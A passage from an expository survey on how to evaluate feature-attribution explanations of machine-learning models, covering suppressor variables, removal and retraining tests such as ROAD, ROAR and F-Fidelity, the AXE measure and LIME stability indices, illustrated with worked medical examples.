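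This second objection applies to the measures, since comparing the numbers directly would distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. The first objection holds if importance means a feature's contribution relative to the average. If it means the change in output per unit change in the feature, the coefficients are the right answer for every input, so a local explanation need not vary. Rawal and colleagues propose a measure, AXE, that needs no reference answer.

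### Suppressor variables and the definition of correctness

Suppressor variables are the clearest example of how much depends on the definition. They help a model only by cancelling noise in other features. Haufe and colleagues describe a target y that is either 1 or −1. The first feature is y plus noise. The second is pure noise, unrelated to y but correlated with the noise in the first.

If both noises have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model uses x₁ − 0.8x₂, which gives the second feature a large weight. This subtraction reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. If the noise is normally distributed, the share of wrong predictions falls from about 16% to 5%.

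*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the target. Because x₂ has no such relation, giving it any importance is an error, and many popular methods did poorly on the paper's benchmark. On a benchmark that takes its answer from the model's behaviour, a score of zero for x₂ would be the error, because raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 0.8.

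Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers must define correctness before they design a method or a benchmark. They would first ask what users need to know, then state that as a formal problem, and only then develop and test methods to solve it. They criticise LIME's inventors for never defining which features it should highlight, which left importance defined only by the algorithm itself.

Their argument for defining the problem first is convincing, since most of the benchmarks above favor methods that share the benchmark's own definition of correctness. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that, for purposes such as checking a model or discovering something about the world, a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all violate this requirement. But a programmer who wants to know whether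 a column can be deleted needs a method that reports x₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different notions of correctness, so their requirement can't be the standard for every benchmark.

### Do the rankings carry over to real models?

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on hand-written networks and on networks trained for the same tasks, which gives some evidence of how stable the ranking of methods is. The table shows the average squared error of four methods, where lower is better.

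| Method | Conflicting features, hand-written | Conflicting features, trained | Interacting features, hand-written | Interacting features, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

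For conflicting features, Integrated Gradients came third on the hand-written networks but first on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a conflict sets the gradients to zero in their hand-written network, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. For interacting features, Integrated Gradients scored perfectly on the hand-written networks but not on the trained ones, where the differences between the four methods were smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the extra error arises because the trained networks don't match the reference answer exactly. KernelSHAP came last in every column, which suggests that poor results on hand-written networks predict results on trained ones better than good results do, although its settings may again be to blame.

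A ranking that can change between two networks that do the same simple task is unlikely to hold reliably for a hospital's network with millions of weights. Liu and colleagues say there is "almost certainly a gap" between their synthetic data and real data. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because ranking the methods on the hospital's network would require the missing reference answer.

Failing a simple synthetic test is more informative than passing one. *AttributionLab* (2023) compares such tests to a controlled laboratory, where researchers can examine a method before anyone deploys it. If a method credits features that have no effect in a network of a few neurons, it needs fixing, even if it works well elsewhere. Passing shows only that the method can handle the behaviour tested.

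Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that is closer to the user's own case. The hospital could copy its X-rays, shuffle the labels, add a watermark to the images given one of the labels, and train the same type of network on them. If its chosen method doesn't highlight the watermark, the hospital has good reason not to rely on it to find unknown artefacts in the real network. A method that highlights the watermark could still miss a difference in brightness between two scanners.

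## Does removing important features test whether an explanation is faithful?

A *removal test* uses the hospital's own network, unlike a dry run with watermarked X-rays, which tests a method on a copy of the hospital's problem. If an explanation ranks glucose as the most important feature for the diabetic patient, a programmer can replace her glucose reading with an average one and measure how far the predicted risk falls. A large fall suggests that the network relied on glucose. The test needs no reference answer and works with any model, so researchers often use it to argue for new methods. In *CID*, for example, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) call their method's explanations of diabetes and heart-disease predictions more faithful because the explanations do better on two removal tests.

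### The tests and their formulas

Suppose a model has d features, and s(x) is the score it gives its prediction for the input x. An explanation ranks the features, and T is the set of the top k. The tester removes a feature by replacing it with a baseline value.

| Test | Formula | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without T) | High |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x with only T) | Low |
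| Deletion curve | Average of s(x without the top k) over k = 1, …, d | Low |
| Insertion curve | Average of s(x with only the top k) over k = 1, …, d | High |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Average size of s(x) − s(x′), where x′ has random noise added to T | High |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | The same, with the noise added to the other features | Low |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the summed attributions of a random set of n features and the fall in score when that set is removed | High |
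| Infidelity | Average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random changes I to the input | Low |

Shanklin and colleagues credit comprehensiveness and sufficiency to DeYoung and colleagues, who used them on text, where removing a feature means deleting a word. They credit infidelity to Yeh and colleagues. In the infidelity formula, Σ φᵢIᵢ is the fall in score that the attribution predicts for the change I, and the expression in square brackets is the actual fall.

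The first six tests use only the ranking. Multiplying every attribution by ten would not change an explanation's score on them or on faithfulness correlation, and only its infidelity score would get worse.

For images, testers usually replace deleted pixels with black but start the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the same convention.

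### Scoring the patient with two drugs

The earlier patient, who smokes and takes two drugs that are harmful only together, has a score of 0.9 against a baseline of 0.1. Her Shapley values, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), rank smoking first, while resetting one feature at a time gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and ranks the two drugs first. If ties go to the first drug, the scores fall as follows:

| Test | Shapley ranking | One-at-a-time ranking | Better result |
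| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the top feature | 0.3 | 0.5 | One-at-a-time |
| Remove the top two | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shapley |
| Keep only the top feature | 0.5 | 0.8 | Shapley |
| Keep only the top two | 0.5 | 0.3 | One-at-a-time |

When the test removes one feature, the one-at-a-time ranking does better because removing a drug takes away the 0.5 that the combination adds. When the test removes two, the Shapley ranking does better. It removes smoking and a drug, which lowers the score to 0.1, while the one-at-a-time ranking removes the second drug, which changes nothing because one drug alone does no harm. If the test keeps features instead of removing them, the Shapley ranking does better with one feature and the one-at-a-time ranking does better with two.

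Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best insertion curve also picks out the best set of features at every size, provided that each best set contains the best set one feature smaller. This patient's features don't meet that condition, because smoking is the best single feature to keep but the best pair is the two drugs. No ranking can therefore be best at both sizes.

The deletion and insertion curves average over all sizes, which gives a single result but hides this conflict. The Shapley ranking is slightly ahead on both curves, with 0.27 against 0.30 for deletion and 0.57 against 0.53 for insertion. But the best order on the deletion curve, with an average of 0.20, is one drug, then smoking, then the other drug. This order ranks the two drugs differently even though the model treats them identically, and it has the worst possible insertion average, 0.47.

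The faithfulness correlation changes sign when features are removed two at a time instead of one. With one feature removed, the correlation is 1 for the one-at-a-time attributions and −1 for the Shapley values. With two removed, these values swap. Every correlation is 1 or −1 because the model is so small that the falls in score take only two different values, but the change of sign doesn't depend on rounding or chance.

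For infidelity, the result depends on which changes the tester makes. If each change removes a single feature, the one-at-a-time attributions have an error of 0 and the Shapley values have an average error of about 0.04. If the only change removes all three features, any method whose attributions add up to the actual fall of 0.8 has an error of 0. The Shapley values add up to 0.8, but the one-at-a-time attributions add up to 1.3, which gives an error of 0.25.

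Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A doctor deciding whether to stop one drug would still have a reason to choose the test that removes one feature. But the word "faithful" alone doesn't specify how many features to remove.

### Does a fall in the score show reliance or surprise?

All eight patients in the worked model are possible, so every altered input was realistic. Altered inputs are rarely all realistic in other models. An all-zero baseline gives a diabetes patient an impossible blood pressure, and blacking out scattered pixels produces a photograph unlike most of those used in training. Training did not determine how the network should respond to these off-distribution inputs. Its score may fall because it lost information it was using or because the input was unlike its training data.

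In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading this test can be. They started with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image using a network's later layers, and replaced a growing share of each map with random noise. Blanking the top pixels of a noisier map should do less damage, so in a good test the correlation between noise and damage would be −1. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it was +0.81, meaning the test generally gave noisier maps better scores.

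A likely reason is that Grad-CAM highlights compact regions, while random noise scatters the blanked pixels across the picture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random pixel order in a comparison of explanation methods and concluded that the score falls partly because the removed pixels are isolated and partly because of the information they contain. On a second image dataset, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 for the same kind of heat map, so plain removal doesn't always fail. A user with an unfamiliar dataset can't easily tell whether it will.

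Adding a little noise instead of removing features doesn't solve the problem. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and ignores x₂. At the input (2, 2), small changes to either feature leave the output at 1, so PGI is zero for both an explanation that names x₁ and one that names x₂. The test can distinguish them only if the noise is wide enough to push x₁ below zero, and noise that wide puts many of the altered points outside the data.

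Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much of a test's result comes from off-distribution images. They compared more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, a standard image network, using 11 ways of filling in removed pixels, such as black, noise or the local average. For each altered image, they computed the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because the insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of filling. Most of the deletion score came from its early steps, when the image is still largely intact.

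The ranking of methods on the deletion curve changed greatly with the filling, whereas the insertion ranking was fairly stable. Picard and colleagues think the insertion curve favours methods that make the picture recognisable to the network in the fewest steps, which is much the same task with every filling, so they don't count this stability in insertion's favour. They also found that the network confidently assigned a class to most images made up only of filling, so a black rectangle that may look empty to a person can act as evidence for a particular class.

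### More realistic filling

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, fills in removed pixels so that they are hard to spot (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

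Rong and colleagues worried about the shape of the removed region as well as its colour. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs using only a map of which pixels an explanation method would remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Filling the region with a single fixed colour leaves its shape visible in the altered picture, which can reveal the class. This leak matters most in tests that retrain the network on altered pictures.

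The ROAD paper's main evidence is that its method makes two versions of the test agree more closely. One version removes the most important pixels first, and the other removes the least important first. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two versions' rankings of eight explanation methods had a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.58. The rankings also became similar to those from tests that retrain the model, but scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. The evaluation library Quantus includes ROAD.

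Agreement between the two versions of the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can disagree even when the test is sound. In the two-drug model, removing features and keeping them gave opposite results although every altered patient was realistic. Rong and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

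Later studies have found that ROAD does not remove the influence of shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring the heat maps, or replacing each value with the largest one nearby, improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons. Neither operation uses the network, so it can't add information about what the network relies on. Blurring makes the removed regions more compact, and an average of distant neighbours is probably a poor substitute for the missing pixels in the middle of a large hole.

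Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tried ROAD on one network trained on satellite images and another trained on photographs of food, removing pixels in both orders. No two of the four resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since ROAD's original correlation of 0.58 would count as weak on their scale. Different networks may need different explanation methods, so the disagreement between the two networks isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. The disagreement between the two orders on the same network is a more serious problem, because ROAD was presented as a consistent test.

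ROAD also needs neighbouring pixels to average. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this restricts it to images. Tabular features, such as a patient's age and insulin level, have no neighbours.

A generative model can also draw a realistic replacement for the removed features. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, using a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also regenerates its inputs and, as a check, compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of items at random.

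Picard and colleagues object that a realistic replacement can restore the information the test was supposed to remove. Their example is the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If an explanation correctly highlights the snow, a generative model will fill the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The score hardly changes, so the correct explanation fails the test. If an explanation wrongly highlights the animal, the generative model may paint snow over it, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

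They instead compute a separate filling for each network by searching for an image that brings activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. In their tests, this filling removed more information than the usual ones and stayed closer to the training data. Part of this result follows from the design, because they measured how much information was removed using the network's final scores, which are computed from that same layer. They also admit that the search may not find the best image.

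In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) combine the results of removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. This changes the score instead of how removed pixels are filled in, and they report consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling them in. Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with more explanation methods and a wider choice of fillings, and found that the consistency did not entirely hold.

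### Training the network to expect gaps

If the altered inputs are unlike the training data, another option is to change the training. Zheng and colleagues' F-Fidelity first fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. It then tests an explanation on this copy by removing a random selection of the features the explanation ranks highest, never more than the share used in fine-tuning. The random gaps contain no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation method.

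The table shows how well three tests rank the noisy heat maps correctly. A score of −1 is perfect. The test in the middle column removes only a random part of the top features and leaves the network unchanged. SmoothGrad-Squared is a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients.

| Heat maps and dataset | Plain removal | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
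| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is never worse than the other two methods here, but in three of the four rows partial removal alone did just as well. Fine-tuning made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still put some maps in the wrong order. When Zheng and colleagues kept the top features and removed the rest, plain removal ordered the image maps perfectly, and it did the same for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

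Ranking copies of one explanation by how much noise they contain is easy compared with choosing between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Explanations from those two methods may both be free of noise and differ only in how they divide credit for an interaction between features. The experiment also assumes that the original heat map was good.

A more basic objection is that F-Fidelity runs on the fine-tuned copy. The copy may have learned to spread its reliance over more features because any of them might be missing, so an explanation that is faithful to the hospital's network could get a poor score. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning the text model that people will use, so that inputs with hidden words are normal for it. Performance didn't drop on any of 16 datasets. But the hospital would have to fine-tune its network this way before putting it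 into service, and an auditor who receives a finished model can't do that.

### Tests that resemble the methods they score

Blücher and colleagues note that removing features is central to both Shapley-based explanations and the tests that score them. If a test removes features in the same way as a particular method, that method has an advantage that may be unrelated to faithfulness.

Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, which explanation methods get the best deletion curves depends on how the tester removes features. If the tester replaces them with zero, the best methods are Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. If the tester adds uniform random noise instead, the best methods are plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

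The earlier model 2x₁ + x₂ shows why. At the input (1, 3), setting each feature to zero changes the output more for x₂, which matches the ranking from Gradient × Input. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which matches the ranking from the gradients. Each method therefore fails one of the two tests, even though both are computed correctly.

The same thing happens with the two drugs. If the tester adds a little noise to the patient's features, the one-at-a-time ranking does better on both PGI and PGU, whether the top set has one feature or two. The conflict between set sizes disappears only because, with small noise, both metrics measure the slopes of the score at the patient's own values, which are exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

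Rawal and colleagues generalise the argument to any test that measures how well an attribution predicts the network's response to a chosen set of altered inputs. For any such test, one can define an explanation method that always picks the attribution with the best score, and no other method can beat it. If the altered inputs are made by adding random noise to the original and the errors are squared, this method is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, it becomes the gradient. If the inputs instead mix the patient's values with average ones, weighted in a particular way, it becomes SHAP. A tester who chooses the altered inputs for an infidelity score therefore also chooses which method will score best, unless there is an independent reason to use those inputs.

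There is sometimes a good reason to replace removed features with particular values. For example, a lender who must tell an applicant how she compares with a typical approved customer has a good reason to replace her values with that customer's. If an explanation method makes the same replacement, its good score is justified. Using the same values in the test and the method is a problem when a researcher chooses them for convenience and then reports the highest-scoring method as the most faithful.

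This test can also help someone hide discrimination. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack that builds models to deceive LIME or SHAP. Such a model uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to make decisions about real people, but switches to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that the explanation method generates. They then checked whether PGI and PGU gave better scores to explanations naming the protected attribute than to those naming the harmless feature. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, PGI failed three times and PGU seven times. For a model of German credit decisions built to deceive LIME, PGI rated the false explanation (0.148) better than the true one (0.032).

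The PGI score was calculated correctly in that case. The model does respond to the harmless feature on altered inputs, and PGI compares the original prediction only with predictions on such inputs. An auditor who explains such a model with LIME and checks the explanation with PGI could therefore be misled at both steps by the same trick.

A researcher can even train an explanation method on the test itself. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce rankings with a high area under the insertion curve. It scored higher than competing methods on faithfulness, but a method should do well on the test it was trained for, so its good results on other measures are more informative. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve directly, but then examines the computation inside the model. The pixels that an explanation keeps may restore the model's confidence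 even though the model reaches its answer by a different internal route than it took with the whole picture. The paper calls this problem "pathway rerouting".

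## Can an explanation be scored without feeding the model altered inputs?

Most problems with removal tests arise because they run the model on altered inputs. An alternative is to train a second predictor on the features that an explanation selects. If the hospital's network relies on glucose, a predictor trained only on glucose should do well, and one trained on all the other features should do badly. Like a removal test, this method doesn't require knowing the correct attribution.

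### Remove and retrain

An influential early version is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They first showed why retraining matters. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. ROAR works as follows:

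1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each level.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method scores.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

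| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |

Gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. This was partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels with large negative attributions last. When they ignored the sign, both methods did slightly better than random.

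The main objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks, not the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues admit this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) counters that ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose two columns hold the same information and the hospital's network uses only one. If an explanation correctly names that column and ROAR removes it, the retrained network can use the other, and accuracy doesn't fall.

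ROAR also favours explanations that highlight compact regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* blanked 90% of the pixels in bird photographs without using the network to choose them. After retraining, accuracy was 62% when the pixels were chosen at random and 5% when they formed a random rectangle. Across three image datasets, the smoothness of the attribution maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, so shape may explain some of these two methods' large lead.

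### When the selection gives away the answer

A second predictor can also learn from an explanation's choice of features, regardless of their values. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector picks pixels, and the predictor receives only those. On handwritten digits, L2X picked a single pixel per image, and its predictor still identified the right digit 96% of the time. The selector had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the pixel's position, for instance by using one position for every 3 and another for every 7. A network retrained on such selections, as in ROAR, can learn the same code.

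Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections that keep each feature with a probability of one half, so the selections contain no code for it to learn. When they gave this predictor L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

EVAL-X can still give high scores to explanations that have little to do with the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations of film-review classifications using nothing from the model except its predicted labels, and these explanations scored well. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) tries to define exactly when an explanation predicts better than the values it shows could justify.

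### AXE

AXE, the measure that Rawal and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the retrained network with a search for similar cases in the data. It follows three principles:

- **Local contextualization:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- **Model relativism:** the score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data.

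Rawal and colleagues argue that measures using a linear model's coefficients as the reference answer do not satisfy local contextualization or model relativism. PGI and PGU, which add noise to the input, do not satisfy on-manifold evaluation.

To score an explanation of the model's prediction for one patient, AXE takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It finds the k other patients in the dataset who are most similar to her on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict the model's output for her. The overall score is the share of patients for whom this prediction matches the model's actual output. Each patient has her own top features and neighbours, so AXE doesn't build one surrogate for the whole dataset.

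To illustrate the calculation, suppose a model outputs "diabetic" when glucose is above 135 mg/dL and uses no other input. The dataset also includes blood pressure and the same glucose reading in mmol/L. The table uses n = 1 and k = 1.

| Patient | Glucose (mg/dL) | Glucose (mmol/L) | Blood pressure | Model's output | Nearest on either glucose column | Nearest on blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
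| A | 148 | 8.2 | 70 | Diabetic | B | D |
| B | 160 | 8.9 | 84 | Diabetic | C | C |
| C | 171 | 9.5 | 88 | Diabetic | B | F |
| D | 99 | 5.5 | 74 | Not diabetic | E | E |
| E | 110 | 6.1 | 76 | Not diabetic | D | D |
| F | 122 | 6.8 | 90 | Not diabetic | E | C |

If the explanations name glucose in mg/dL, every patient has the same output as her nearest neighbour, and the score is 6/6. If they name blood pressure, only B, D and E do, and the score is 3/6. In the table, no patient is her own neighbour, though the published algorithm doesn't specify whether one can be. If patients were their own neighbours, every explanation would score 6/6 with k = 1.

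### Choosing n and k

For the diabetic patient whose four explanations disagreed, Rawal and colleagues used n = 4 and k = 5. Gradients scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. They conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful for predicting the model's output. But with five neighbours, these scores are consistent with two, three, four and five of them being classified as diabetic, so each method would differ from the next by only one neighbour. In a majority vote, all but the gradient method would predict the right output. AXE also can't show whether BMI counted towards the diagnosis or against it, because it ignores signs.

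Computing the score for every n and taking the area under the resulting curve avoids having to choose n. It also makes the order of the features matter. Rawal and colleagues tried k values of 1, 3, 5 and 9 and got broadly similar results.

The score also depends on the columns' units. In the small example with n = 2, explanations that name blood pressure and glucose score 6/6 when glucose is in mg/dL. They score 3/6 when it is in mmol/L, because the differences in glucose are then so small that blood pressure determines the neighbours. A tester should therefore rescale the columns before scoring.

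### Comparisons with earlier measures

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on the earlier model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, where PGI works only with unrealistically wide noise. The data formed four clusters of 5,000 points, one in each quadrant. For the input (2, 2), an explanation naming x₁ scored about 1 and one naming x₂ scored about 0.5. The x₁ explanation scored higher for every k they tried, up to 10,000.

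They then used OpenXAI to compare AXE with eight earlier measures on four real datasets, with a linear model and a neural network for each. One of the seven explanation methods assigned importance at random. None of the earlier measures reliably separated the random explanations from the rest, and PGI and PGU ranked the random ones particularly well. This is good evidence against those measures. The agreement between versions of AXE is weaker evidence for AXE, since they differ only in k and would share any flaw in the basic idea.

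Rawal and colleagues report in their 2026 follow-up that AXE had a 100% success rate in identifying explanations made to hide the use of a protected attribute.

### Is a predictive feature one that the model uses?

The small example also contains a false explanation with a perfect score. The model ignores the mmol/L column, but explanations that name this column score 6/6 because it duplicates the column the model uses. A removal test would expose the mistake, since changing the mmol/L column alone never changes the output. But the test has to create a patient whose two glucose readings contradict each other, which on-manifold evaluation rules out.

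A better way of finding neighbours wouldn't help. Consider a second model that uses only the mmol/L column and outputs "diabetic" above 7.5, the same threshold. The two models give the same output for every real patient. Any score based only on the data, the explanation and those outputs must therefore give an explanation the same score for both models, even though the models use different columns. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal such differences between models that make similar predictions. AXE can reward this only if the models give different outputs for at least some real patients.

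AXE can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model outputs "high risk" if a patient takes exactly one of two drugs, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing whether the patient takes one of the drugs still leaves both outputs equally likely, so with n = 1 an explanation that lists either drug scores no better than one that lists an irrelevant feature. With n = 2, an explanation that lists both drugs gets a perfect score.

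Predictiveness is therefore closer to what Chen and colleagues call being true to the data than to faithfulness, since a feature can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. AXE was inspired by forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict a model's outputs. A predictive explanation is enough for a clinician who wants to anticipate the network's output for the next patient, since either glucose column will do. But a programmer who trusted the false explanation and deleted the mg/dL column would break the model. An auditor has a similar problem if postcode closely tracks race, because explanations naming either one would get nearly the same score.

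### Other measures without a reference answer

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tests surrogate models such as LIME's by comparing their outputs with the original model's on a chosen set of inputs, which can be real ones. The basic measure is D, the average squared difference between the two. "Target-Model Skill" compares it with the error of a simple reference predictor, such as a constant:

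skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

A perfect surrogate has a skill score of 1, and one no better than the reference scores 0. The score depends on how close the test points are to the input being explained. In an experiment with two artificial features, surrogates had an average skill of 0.74 over a wide neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to that input. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so the low skill there had little effect on the overall average.

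Burger also found that surrogates can predict a model's outputs equally well and still give different explanations. For 250 people in a census dataset, he fitted LIME's surrogate to records resembling each person's, then fitted it again after shuffling columns to break the correlations between features. The top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he simply drew a new sample. The average squared error on each person's 50 nearest real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations over another.

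The measure did separate them from surrogates fitted with LIME's own sampling, which had an error of 0.0172 and a different top feature in 90% of cases. But LIME's sampling covers a wider population, so a test on near neighbours favours surrogates fitted to near neighbours.

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes MSI, a score for image explanations that needs no reference answer but still requires altered inputs. It rewards an explanation if the model classifies images correctly from the highlighted pixels but not from the rest, then subtracts the share of the image that is highlighted. In one example, two explanations of the same image had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, but the one that highlighted 25% of the image got an MSI of 0.62, while the one that highlighted 89% got −0.02.

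MSI still runs the model on masked images, so the objection about off-distribution inputs applies to it as well. The size penalty also favors short explanations, so a faithful explanation will score badly if the model uses most of the image, as a detector of sepia-toned photographs might.

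## Is a stable explanation a better one?

Another way to score an explanation without a reference answer is to change something, compute the explanation again and measure how far it moves. Researchers call an explanation *stable* or *robust* if it moves little, but the thing they change can be:

- only the random numbers, when they run the software again on the same patient and model
- the patient, when they alter her values slightly
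- the model, when they replace it with another that predicts equally well

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also lists changes to a method's settings. There is less reason to expect the same explanation after such a change, because a setting such as LIME's kernel width helps define what the numbers mean.

### Running the software again

LIME draws its artificial rows at random, so a second run on the same patient returns different coefficients and sometimes a different top feature, as in Burger's census experiment. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores that measure this variation across repeated runs.

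The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) measures how consistently LIME keeps the same features across runs. For every pair of runs, it takes the share of features that both runs kept, then averages these shares. Suppose LIME keeps three features per run. Two runs return glucose, BMI and age, and a third returns glucose, BMI and insulin. The three pairs share 3/3, 2/3 and 2/3 of their features, so the VSI is 78%.

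The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients across runs. For each feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient from each run and finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. It then averages this share over the features. If glucose has intervals of 0.30–0.40, 0.35–0.45 and 0.42–0.52 in three runs, two of the three pairs overlap, so glucose scores 67%.

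A high CSI doesn't mean that the coefficients are precise, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. If the formula for the intervals is right, about 99% of pairs will overlap however noisy the coefficients are. A low CSI therefore mainly indicates variation that the formula did not predict.

Visani and colleagues tried both scores on loan data from Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven features each time. One choice of settings gave high stability, but with a different kernel width and ridge penalty (which shrinks the coefficients towards zero), the explanations varied greatly from run to run. The stable explanation included the applicant's credit score and his lack of unpaid instalments, which Visani and colleagues say makes sense financially. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but they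 accept that a stable explanation may still approximate the model poorly.

Drawing more rows reduces the noise, but the formula for the coefficients' variance implies that halving the typical error takes four times as many rows. Suppose the coefficients for glucose and BMI would be 0.30 and 0.29 with unlimited rows, and each has a typical error of 0.02 with LIME's default of 5,000 rows. If the errors are independent, about 36% of runs will rank BMI first. The share falls to 24% with 20,000 rows and is close to zero with 500,000.

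Fixing the random seed makes every run identical and raises the VSI to 100%. This helps an auditor who needs to reproduce an explanation, but it doesn't remove the noise. If a hospital fixes the seed and uses 5,000 rows, there is a 36% chance that every run will give the same wrong order.

A wider kernel can also make LIME more stable, since more of the artificial rows then influence the fit, but it makes the surrogate less local. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting that still fits the model well, as measured by R². Plain gradients and TreeSHAP involve no random sampling, so they repeat exactly without this trade-off, but they can still contradict each other.

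### Explaining a nearly identical patient

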